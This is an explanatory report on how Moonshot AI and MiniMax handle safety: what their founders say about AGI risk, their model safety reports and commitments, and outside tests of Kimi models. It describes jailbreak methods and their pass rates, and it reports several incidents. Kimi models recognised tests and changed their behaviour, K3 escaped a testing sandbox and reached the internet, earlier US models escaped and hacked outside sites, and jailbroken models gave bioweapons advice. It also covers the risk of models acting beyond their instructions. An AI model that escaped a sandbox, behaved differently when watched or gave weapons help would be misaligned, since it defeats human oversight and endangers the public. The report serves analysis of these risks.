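# Safety leadership and stated AI-risk views at Moonshot AI and MiniMax

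## The two companies and what their founders say about AGI and its risks

Moonshot AI and MiniMax are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding tools. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Its chatbot and models are both called Kimi, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translation of one of Yang's early interviews. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2022. The company makes text models (the M series), a video generator called Hailuo and voice models. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Yang Shasha (杨沙沙) reported in *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, an interview with Yan for the state-owned newspaper *Global Times*, that MiniMax had nearly 400 staff and 212 million users at the time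 of the listing.

Both firms matter outside China. Combs reported in *Who is Zhilin Yang?* (2026) that US stocks fell when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com, in *Yang Zhilin* (2026), ranked K3 as China's most advanced open-weight model to date.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. This complicates safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer can train some safeguards into the model, but anyone who has the weights can try to train them out. Other safeguards, such as filters on the developer's own servers, have no effect on copies run elsewhere. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some of those capabilities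 are steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both founders say their companies are working towards AGI.

### Who answered for safety

MiniMax had a named head of AI safety by December 2026. In May 2026, its *Management Team* web page for investors listed four people, none of whom had safety in their job description. Yan was chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, responsible for strategy and particularly for AI research. Yun Yeyi, the chief operating officer, oversaw products and sales. Zhao Pengyu led research on language models, and Zhou Yucong led research on visual models. Judging only from these titles, Yan would presumably have made the final decision on whether to hold a model back. The page covers only the top of the company, so MiniMax may have had a safety team lower down.

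Yang is Moonshot's public face. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, he talks at length about whom he wants to hire, such as researchers with a "tech vision" and people who can unlearn their old successes, but he names nobody who is responsible for safety. Moonshot may well have had people working on safety whom he had no reason to mention when discussing recruiting.

So for most of this period the founders' own remarks are the best public guide to how the two firms thought about danger.

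### Yang Zhilin, 2024 to 2026

Yang's first long interviews date from February 2024, when Moonshot had about 80 employees. The technology publication Overseas Unicorn ran the earlier one on 21 February. The interviewers asked whether a model company should tell investors a story about AGI or about a hugely popular app, and Yang said both were goals in themselves. He said he wanted to combine "OpenAI's technology idealism" (ChinaTalk's translation) with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

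Safety came up only indirectly. The interviewers mentioned that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, stresses interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model), and asked for Yang's view. He replied that interpretability is "fundamentally about trust", and that a model which never made things up would not need it. He said more scale and the right training data would stop models from making things up. This treats trust as a question of accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model can still be dangerous, for instance if it gives someone a correct recipe for a weapon. People who study interpretability for safety reasons also hope to catch a model that gives correct answers while working towards something its developers did not intend.

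After calling the pursuit of AGI an enormous gamble, the same interviewers asked Yang about the cost and whether he had considered AGI's ultimate effect on society. Yang was confident only that productivity would rise greatly. He also thought that training models on many languages and cultures would influence people's values, that fewer people might work purely for money, and that more of life might move into digital or intellectual spaces. This optimistic view of jobs leaves out how people who stop working for money would live.

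On concentrated power, Yang predicted that top companies might dominate for five years, but that in fifty years AGI would be a commodity like electricity. That may be right, but if a few firms are going to abuse a lead, they will do it in the early years, and he did not address that risk.

Eight days later Tencent News published an interview in which Zhang Xiaojun pressed Yang harder. Zhang asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who keeps warning about AI safety. Yang took the warnings as a sign of Hinton's confidence that the technology would keep improving, and contrasted him with Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about language models. He did not say whether Hinton was right about the danger. Zhang then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he ended up running the world's most powerful AI company. Yang answered that some of the preconditions for thinking about this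 were still missing, but that Moonshot was willing to work with other parts of society and to put more safety measures into its models. Finally, Zhang asked what he would least like to see if AGI kept developing. Yang named nothing, and said he was optimistic that AGI would carry civilisation to its next stage.

"Too early" is a reasonable answer from the head of an 80-person start-up whose models trailed OpenAI's, but it is hard to reconcile with Yang's own timeline. In the same conversation, he expected "some degree of AGI" within three years. One of two milestones he hoped to reach in two to three years was AI that keeps improving without human data. He had told Overseas Unicorn that models a couple of generations on should be able to evolve by themselves. Self-improvement is close to the centre of most worries about losing control of AI, but Yang described it only as a way round the shortage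 of training data.

At a November 2024 press event for k0-math, a reasoning model, someone asked Yang about competition with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. He said he preferred to think about users, and that achieving AGI would be a great outcome no matter who did it. The remark is gracious toward competitors. Taken literally, it also makes a strong claim about risk, that it matters little who builds AGI or how carefully, though he probably did not intend it that way.

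Yang's most direct answer on catastrophe comes from a ninety-minute interview around the time of Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model. *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter summary from The AI Corner, doesn't date the interview. The English quotations are rough, with "Claude" rendered as "Cloud", so they are good evidence of what Yang meant but may not match his exact words.

"AGI may be a direction," Yang said in this interview. "It may not be a certain step." He said that models already beat 99% of people at mathematics and programming contests, and that those wins came one field at a time. He compared AI with the steam engine, where the mechanical breakthrough came quickly but the reorganisation of the economy took a century. He had earlier likened his company to a climber on an unknown snowy mountain, and now he hoped the mountain had no end. He was reading *The Beginning of Infinity*,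 the physicist David Deutsch's book on the growth of knowledge, and took from it that problems are inevitable but can be solved.

Yang does not seem to have considered what his "no finish line" view implies for safety. If AGI never arrives on a particular day, a developer cannot wait until then to be careful. It has to choose specific capabilities to watch for, which is most of what a safety framework consists of. The view is therefore a decent argument for having such a framework, though in the summary it serves as an argument to keep going.

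Near the end, the interviewer asked whether AI might destroy civilisation. Yang answered "I don't think so", then added that "you can't say that there is no risk" but that "we can do a lot of things". On 29 November 2026, Nice科技AI (2026) posted a video clip of what looks like the same exchange, titled *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在*. In the caption, Yang calls AI an amplifier of human civilisation and a huge lever, then concedes that one cannot say the risk does not exist. The caption omits his opening "I don't think so", so anyone who reads only the caption will think Yang was more worried than he was.

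The AI Corner lists no measures, so it is unclear what Yang thought could be done. The newsletter describes his position with the phrase "survivable risk", which is its own wording and not a quotation. The part on jobs is also nearly all paraphrase. In it, Yang divides human meaning into creation, experience and love, and expects AI to take over most creative work but leave the other two alone. He thinks the economic transition will take years and that society will have to rebuild the way people capture value. This is more sober than his 2024 account, since he at least admits that something has to be rebuilt.

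Yang gave these thin answers despite knowing the field. In the same interview he brought up reward hacking, a standard example of how training can go wrong, in which a system learns to score well on its measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. He applied the idea to managing staff, who will also game a target, and admitted that he had not yet found the right balance between instructing people and rewarding them.

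Yang spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a rival developer, hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. His talk was technical, mostly about training efficiency and long documents, but near the end he brought up, unprompted, a conversation he had had with Kimi. He said everyone in the field was working on AGI or superintelligence, which might let people explore the universe alongside AI but might also threaten humanity. He then gave a reason for continuing anyway.

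Yang was probably quoting Kimi when he said "my answer is that I would still choose to continue development." The machine-translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) gives the passage in the first person without quotation marks, so the line could be Yang's or the model's. But according to the summary of the talk in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he was quoting Kimi. Yang plainly endorsed the answer, since he called it very enlightening and went straight on to his hopes for K4, K5 and so on up to K100 over the next ten to twenty years.

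The argument is that AI is more than a tool because it extends human cognition. Some cancers still cannot be cured, energy problems remain unsolved and social institutions need better design. On this view, giving up AI development would mean giving up the upper limit of what civilisation could reach. Every technological breakthrough carries risk, but people may manage this one well, so fear should not stop progress.

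Yang's argument has some force against abandoning AI for good, but few critics ask for that. Current proposals are for developers to test more before release, slow down, or keep certain capabilities from the public, and a developer could do all of these without limiting what humanity can eventually achieve. The argument also counts the potential humanity would lose by stopping, but not that a catastrophe of the kind Yang had just mentioned would destroy both that potential and what humanity already has. It depends mostly on the claim that people may manage the risks well, and Yang doesn't explain how they would.

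The reasons for Moonshot to continue also came from a model that Moonshot itself had trained. A few sentences earlier, Yang had said that creating a model is essentially creating a worldview, including the values a good AI should pursue. The model's output is therefore fair evidence of how it was trained, but very weak evidence that its reasons are good.

In March 2026 Yang spoke at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, under the title "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the limits of intelligence". Li Wenyao (李文瑶, 2026) reported in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟* that Yang's central claim was that large models convert energy into intelligence, and that the competition is over how efficiently they do it. The title reflects a change in his view of open models. Two years earlier he had told Tencent News that open models trailed closed ones, and that a company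 with a leading model would most likely be unreasonable to release it, since laggards had more to gain. At AGI-Next he said he hoped that Chinese open models would set standards. He based both positions on competition, and neither addressed what others might do with the weights.

Yang conceded a risk to civilisation and gave his views on work and on who would end up with AGI, but none of his remarks here address misuse, such as someone using Kimi to break into a hospital's network. For a company that gives its model weights away, misuse is arguably the most immediate danger and the one where its own choices matter most.

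### Yan Junjie and "AI for everyone"

Yan's main public statement on AGI is "Everyone's AI", a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. MiniMax (2025) published the transcript, so the wording is the company's own. Yan chose which questions to address, and the one closest to risk was whether a few companies would monopolise AI.

He thought not, and gave three reasons. Developers train their models for different ends, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, so different models will coexist. Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. And open-source development is quickly catching up with closed models, though the best performance may stay closed. He also said that the price of running a leading model had dropped tenfold in a year and could drop tenfold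 again in the next year or two. Much of the extra computing power was going into research, where good experiments and good ideas also count, so companies with less of it could keep up. He believed AGI would become a reality and "must serve the many, not the few". He said that no single company would produce it, and that it would be "built together with users" and should belong to everyone.

This could be the start of an argument about risk. Many people who worry about AI fear that whoever controls the strongest systems will gain power that nobody can check, and having many developers is one possible answer. To make that case, Yan would have had to show that wide access prevents the abuse of power, and address the obvious drawback that it also gives the capability to people who mean harm. He did neither. His three reasons are forecasts about an industry: products will differ, customers will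 mix suppliers, and cheap competitors will catch up. Even "alignment", which in safety research means getting a model to do what people intend, appears in the transcript as a way for one company's models to have a different character from another's.

Paying a few cents to use a model also gives users no control over how its developer trains it or when the developer releases the next one. Yan said that AGI should belong to all of us but did not propose a mechanism for this, such as a vote for users or an outside body with a veto. Six months later MiniMax had shareholders, who, unlike users, have a claim on the company.

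Yan's interview with the *Global Times* in late January 2026 makes a commercial reading of his views on AGI hard to avoid. It followed a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang took advice from entrepreneurs and experts, including Yan, on the government's annual report and the next five-year plan. The interviewer, Yang Shasha, asked ten questions, on topics including the company's name, its young staff, competition with the United States and the next breakthrough. None concerned safety, and Yan did not bring it up, though that means little in a friendly business profile. His comment on AGI is more informative because he gave it as a reason for selling abroad. Yang had asked whether MiniMax faced technological blockades or exclusion from foreign markets. Yan replied that the market was growing, that MiniMax's M2 model cost a tenth as much as top competitors, and that the company had planned to be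 global from the start because AGI, if it comes, must be infrastructure for all humanity.

The only danger Yang Shasha raised was a financial bubble. Yan's test for a bubble was whether an industry really lowers the barrier to production and creates new kinds of consumption, and he cited MiniMax's 212 million users as proof of real demand. He said MiniMax would always be growing as long as it could lower that barrier a little further, which makes "AI for everyone" a growth strategy too.

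The slogan is not a position on whether AGI is dangerous. It may still be sincere, because cheap AI benefits many people and a founder can believe in it while profiting from it.

Two other statements by Yan also bear on risk. In the keynote he reported that AI supported or generated over 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis, and that better models were helping the company build still better ones. He told the *Global Times* that the next breakthrough would depend on whether AI could do the work of an AI researcher, including exploring and learning on its own. He attributed the prediction that disruptive development will come in 2027 to some people in the industry, though a subheading in the article omits that attribution. He was describing roughly the same process of self-improvement that Yang had looked forward to in 2024, and he too presented it as progress, without saying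 who would check the results.

Yan has also talked about AI's effect on work. He said that MiniMax's nearly 400 people could match the output of a thousand, partly because software "interns" wrote code and screened job applications. In July he had said that AI had taken over basic data labelling, while the human labellers moved up to supervising and to teaching models how to reason. He offered both as evidence of efficiency. He did not say, in Shanghai or to the *Global Times*, whether there are enough supervising jobs for everyone who used to label data.

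## What the 2025 model reports and public commitments disclosed

Technical reports, in which developers describe how they built a model and how it scored, are a better place to look for safety work than founders' interviews. MiniMax published two in 2025, for MiniMax-01 in January and MiniMax-M1 in June. Moonshot published one for Kimi K2 in July and revised it in February 2026. By February 2025 MiniMax had also signed two sets of public safety commitments.

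### How Moonshot trained and tested Kimi K2

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes safety work that starts in post-training, the stage after general training on text. Moonshot's staff wrote a first set of prompts by hand, covering common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An "attack" model then repeatedly rewrote prompts to draw unsafe answers from a target model, for example by presenting the request as role play, a story or an academic discussion. A third model judged whether each attempt had worked. Moonshot lists this process among its reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model learns from scores, so the third model's judgments presumably served as the scores.

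K2 also graded some of its own answers. On open-ended tasks, it compared pairs of its outputs against written criteria whose aims included safety, helpfulness and creativity. Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, but it let the model weigh them against its "internal priors". That is sensible for creative writing but less reassuring for safety, because a model that fails to recognize why a request is dangerous when answering it will probably also fail to do so when grading the answer.

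Moonshot then red-teamed the finished model, deliberately trying to make K2 misbehave. It used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that writes hostile prompts and analyses the replies, and tested three other open models in the same way: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Moonshot compares K2 with the closed models Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini on coding and mathematics in the report, but it left them out of the safety test.

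The test covered 47 topics in five groups. The "harmful" group included hate speech and self-harm, and the "criminal" group ranged from copyright violations to chemical and biological weapons. The "misinformation" group included political opinions and endorsing a competitor as well as invented facts. The other two groups were privacy and security, with malicious code under security.

Moonshot tested each topic in several ways. It asked directly, encoded the request in Base64 (which turns text into a string of letters and digits), or used prompt injection, which plants text meant to override the model's instructions. It also used "iterative jailbreaks", in which the attacker keeps revising a prompt that has failed, and "Crescendo", which starts with a harmless conversation and escalates. Each combination of topic and method got three prompts, or six where the tool worked in both English and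 Chinese. People reviewed the results over several rounds. One reviewer handled all the cases in a given test set, which makes the marking consistent but means that one person's blind spots affect the whole set.

When the request was direct, K2 passed at least 97% of the time in every group except security, where it passed 78%. The iterative jailbreak was much harder:

| Pass rate under iterative jailbreak (%) | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
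|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92 | 67 | 73 | 75 |
| Criminal | 58 | 21 | 26 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 64 | 54 | 84 | 70 |
| Privacy | 77 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| Security | 44 | 61 | 44 | 78 |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the rows in which K2 did badly. In its commentary, it highlights the harmful row and says K2 did relatively well on some complex cases without any tuning for the test. However, K2 may have been better prepared for one kind of attack. Its safety training used a model that kept rewriting prompts until one got through, which is close to what an iterative jailbreak does. The training's hand-written prompts also covered violence, fraud and discrimination, which belong mostly to the two groups where K2 came first. Under Crescendo, K2 lost its lead in the harmful group, passing 65% against 86% for Qwen3.

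The percentages in the criminal row appear to rest on only 66 prompts per model. The group had eleven topics, six prompts per topic would make 66, and all four published rates fit that number: K2 passed 38 times, Qwen3 35, DeepSeek-R1 17 and DeepSeek-V3 14. With so few prompts, chance alone can move a rate like K2's by about 12 points in either direction, so its lead over Qwen3 means very little. Its lead over the two DeepSeek models is too large to attribute to chance.

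K2 therefore failed about 28 times. Roughly six of the 66 prompts would have concerned chemical and biological weapons, but Moonshot gives no results by topic, so K2 could have failed all six or none. A pass rate also does not distinguish a vague paragraph about nerve agents from a working recipe. To find out whether K2 could help someone build a weapon, Moonshot would have needed experts to check how accurate and useful K2's answers were.

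Real attackers can also retry. If each new prompt had an independent 42% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried three would succeed about four times in five. The true figure could be higher or lower, since attempts on the same topic are not independent. A model that refused everything would pass most of these tests, and Moonshot describes no check on whether K2 refused harmless requests.

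Moonshot admits that human review brings in some subjectivity, and that some prompts lost their meaning after repeated rewriting, so a model could pass by answering a request that was no longer dangerous. It also says that tests involving misuse of software tools suit agents better and may have limited relevance for "base LLMs". This last point is odd, because the report's subtitle is "Open Agentic Intelligence" and Moonshot presents tool use as one of K2's main strengths, which arguably made those tests the most important.

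The biggest gap comes from the release of the model weights. Moonshot tested K2-Instruct, which had safety training, but it also published the weights of the base model, which had none. The pass rates don't measure how the base model will behave, or how K2-Instruct will behave after someone retrains it.

### What MiniMax wrote about safety

MiniMax described its safety training in some detail in *MiniMax-01* (January 2025). It reported scoring the model's answers during post-training for correctness, truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness score drew on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against written principles. MiniMax's criteria covered safety, appropriate content and legal compliance. An early version of the model did the judging, using prompts that MiniMax had checked against human ratings.

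MiniMax wrote some of the training questions for specific categories of harm with help from safety experts, collected others that real users had posted on the web, and had the early model produce the rest as variations on typical red-team attacks. It also built helpfulness into the safety rules to prevent needless refusals.

MiniMax says the result gives "robust protection against potential misuse", citing a score of 90.9 on its own safety benchmark. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.9 and 95.0, three versions of GPT-4o scored between 79.7 and 85.4, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.9. MiniMax deserves credit for publishing a comparison in which a rival came first, but the score is hard to interpret without the questions. MiniMax drew its in-house tests mainly from conversations with users of its Hailuo AI assistant, many of them in Mandarin, so the benchmark probably reflects what ordinary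 Chinese users ask more than what a determined attacker would try. If it follows the training criteria, it may also reward compliance with Chinese content law, which is different from refusing to help with a weapon.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), published five months later, omits this material and has no safety section or safety benchmark. M1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and most of the paper is about how to train such a model cheaply. MiniMax rewarded M1 for correct answers in mathematics, logic and programming. On about 25,000 general tasks, another model judged M1's answers, either by comparing them with a known solution or by rating them better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer. MiniMax describes these judgements in terms of correctness, quality and following instructions, and does not mention harm.

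MiniMax found one fault in the judge, which scored longer answers higher even when they were no better. M1 could have raised its scores by padding its answers, a simple case of reward hacking. MiniMax watched for this throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without improving. The same careful monitoring could catch a judge that rewarded dangerous answers, but MiniMax does not report having looked for that.

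M1 may or may not have inherited the January safety training. MiniMax built it on the MiniMax-01 text model, which it calls "our base model" in the passage on further training. If that means the model before post-training, M1 would have inherited none of the harmlessness training. If MiniMax started from the finished model, M1 would have inherited the safety training, but the extensive training on mathematics and code that followed could have weakened it. MiniMax may also have reused its safety data and seen no need to say so in a paper about efficiency.

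### The two mid-2025 reports against a checklist

Someone deciding whether to trust an open-weight model would want to know at least the following:

| Item | *Kimi K2* | *MiniMax-M1* |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | A few prompts on each, with no results by topic and no measure of how useful the answers would be | Nothing reported |
| Deception or loss of control | No dedicated test; a check in training for false claims to have followed instructions, and one test topic on "excessive agency" | No dedicated test; monitoring for padded answers |
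| Outside safety testers | None named | None named |
| Conditions for release | None stated | None stated |
| Named safety staff | None; contributors in alphabetical order without roles | None; contributors in alphabetical order without roles |

Moonshot thanks two external teams for helping to evaluate K2's coding results, so it evidently saw value in independent checks on capability. It ran the safety test itself, using an outside tool.

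The blank cells reflect what the companies chose to publish, and either company may have run tests that it kept private. But users who download the weights can rely only on what is public, and neither report specifies what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

### What MiniMax promised

MiniMax had by then promised to do much of what is on this checklist. In December 2024 it was among the first seventeen companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). It is listed as Shanghai Xiyu Technology (稀宇科技), the same Chinese name used in the *Global Times* headline on Yan Junjie's interview. The first signatories also included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but not Moonshot.

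Signatories promise to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, though the text does not require them to name that person publicly. They also promise to set up specialised teams and have red-team experts test models before each release or update. They commit to taking "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which the text does not specify, and to telling the public about risks through model documentation or similar channels. Other clauses cover data protection, computer security, and research on uncontrollable behaviour in agents.

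The international commitments go further on when companies should stop. Neither Moonshot nor MiniMax was among the sixteen companies that agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024. The government added more companies on 7 February 2025, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax was one of them. Moonshot does not appear to have joined.

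The first three commitments appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They require a company to assess the risks of its most advanced models, including before deployment, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it will keep risks below them. The sixth, which the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces, calls for assigned roles and enough resources to do this. Signatories must also publish a safety framework, and they must not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

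MLex noted that signatories were expected to share their frameworks before a summit in Paris that began the Monday after MiniMax joined. When METR updated its survey in March 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. At least eight of the twenty signatories had not, including MiniMax, which had had only a month to write a serious policy.

The M1 report in June is harder to excuse. It came four months after MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments and six after it joined the Chinese ones, yet it contains no risk assessment, threshold, red-team result or warning about misuse. MiniMax could reply that the Seoul text covers only "frontier" models and that M1 trailed the best closed models on many tests. But the Chinese commitment to test models before release is not limited to frontier models. MiniMax may have done the tests, and it may have disclosed the risks elsewhere, but not in the main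 document about the model. Moonshot was not an original signatory to either set of commitments, yet it published more about the safety of K2 than MiniMax did about M1, so signing was a poor guide to what a company would disclose.

One reason to take the Chinese promises seriously is that China's industry ministry guides the alliance behind them, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Singer adds that the alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These voluntary pledges may therefore also become the basis for regulation. Singer finds the Chinese commitments strikingly similar to the Seoul ones, except that they cover data, infrastructure and open-source releases in more detail, while Seoul focuses on red lines.

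The Chinese commitments became more similar to the Seoul ones in July 2025, at the same Shanghai conference where Yan gave his "Everyone's AI" keynote. Wang Miao (汪淼, 2025) reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that a state research academy and its partners had released an expanded version that added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI. The academy said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice.

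## Outside assessments of both firms, January to September 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a successor to K2, without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did one. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, April 2026) compares the model with two closed US models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It covers refusal rates on weapons-related requests, political censorship, and misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

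Models can often tell when someone is testing them for misalignment, which makes the results harder to trust. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* story about Neo Research, a Singapore safety lab. The lab put models into fictional situations that seemed to threaten their goals or continued operation. Several Chinese models recognised the test and changed their behaviour, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this kind of awareness. The figure is second-hand, from a cryptocurrency exchange's news page. If it is roughly right, a Kimi model's good behaviour in a staged scenario is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

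### The UK and US governments test Kimi K3

Moonshot put K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint study of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

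A week was quick for this kind of work. In *Red Lines*, a June report for a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) had complained that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late. Remler wanted them within 72 hours of a release.

The testers used two main measures. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Milestones include crashing the program and reading and writing memory that should be off limits. The last and most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the target.

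The other measure was a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to test how far a model can carry an attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with a foothold in the network and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

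The testers compared K3 with the leading US models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. The US average on ExploitBench comes from *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, ThreatCluster's digest of press coverage.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
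| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the cyber range, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the range, of 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 earned its whole ExploitBench score on the lower milestones and did not reach code execution in any of the 41 tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that it can rarely do so, because if it could reach code execution on even 7% of flaws like these, it would probably have succeeded at least once. UK AISI and CAISI describe K3 as significantly below the most recent leading models on both measures.

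The single complete attack on the range matters more than its place in the table suggests. The testers conclude from it that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. At a true rate of 10%, an attacker who made seven independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At Moonshot's launch prices, 100 million tokens would cost between $30 (if all were cached input) and $1,500 (if all were output), which a small criminal group could afford.

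The range is also easier than a real network because it has no defenders or defensive software, models are not penalised for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end. K3's one success is therefore not evidence that it could get through a well-run bank's network.

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary, partly because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench, while the estimates for other models use more tasks and cover more kinds of hacking. K3 could be better or worse at the skills they did not measure.

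The comparison with US models needs the most care because the testers switched off those models' system-level safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The table is therefore a fair guide to capability, but it overstates the practical gap for someone who wants to break into a network and cannot get past a US company's safeguards. That person may find K3 more useful, even though it is the weaker model.

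Trailing the leading models doesn't protect anyone for long. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, summarised an AISI study of 70 narrow hacking tests, in which recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 once its weights were released. Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far behind they are. The argument seems right on this point, because a model that can break into a hospital's badly defended network is a threat to that hospital even if a US model could do it more reliably.

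### What Moonshot published about K3

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), contains no safety evaluation, and neither does the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, which accompanies the download. Most people who try the model will read these two pages. The model card has scores on dozens of benchmarks for coding, office work, research and vision, but none for refusing dangerous requests. Moonshot published a technical report with more detail on training and evaluation when it released the weights, four days after the government assessment.

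Because Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark includes some cybersecurity and safety tasks, the company disclosed in a footnote to the model card how often rival models refused them. Of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a fallback, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot lists no refusals for K3. Safeguards can only lower a model's score on a capability benchmark, so the disclosure is fair to the competitors, whose scores might otherwise understate their abilities.

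The launch post includes one warning relevant to safety. Under limitations, Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot attributes this to training K3 for long and difficult tasks, and advises users who need firm limits to write them into K3's instructions. That may help when K3 takes unwanted initiative in office work, but it does nothing to stop a user who wants K3 to overstep.

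### The sandbox escape and the harmful answers

In early August 2026, the US cybersecurity start-up Frontier reported that K3 had escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. The sandbox came from AISI and was used to test K3's ability to defend against attacks, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. K3 reached the internet because the sandbox was misconfigured.

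Unlike K3, the US models that escaped earlier also hacked outside institutions, including Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their models (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, a page in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the K3 escape as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The page's text is AI-generated, does not represent the OECD's official view, and includes no response from Moonshot.

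The testers, not Moonshot, misconfigured the sandbox. But K3 got out through a gap they had left by accident, which resembles the behaviour Moonshot had warned about three weeks earlier. A company that gives K3 access to its own systems is at least as likely to make a configuration mistake as a specialist testing team.

The September findings come from Mindgard, a British firm that sells AI security testing. In July, it found that it could bypass the safeguards on two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and get advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) relays the BBC's reporting. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a compromised Kimi would then give unprompted recommendations on other harmful subjects. The firm also believed that attackers could use a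 compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers hosting it and launch attacks from there.

The article mentions no expert check on whether the weapons advice would have worked. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, although that does not make the finding false.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day the K3 weights came out, and again a week later. It heard nothing until the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September. Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard, and it began an internal review. Missing an email is an ordinary failure that a dedicated channel for safety reports would prevent, but the only contact on K3's model card is a general support address.

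In its email to Mindgard, Moonshot said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This could be true and still not answer the complaint, because a refusal rate means little unless the developer also says how hard the testers tried. In Moonshot's own 2025 tests, K2 refused almost every direct request for help with a crime but did far worse when the attacker kept revising the prompt.

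### Hosted and downloaded copies

Some of K3's safeguards are part of Moonshot's service, not the model. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research tried to measure the difference by comparing K3 as Moonshot hosts it with the official weights running at another company, Together, with no filter in front of them.

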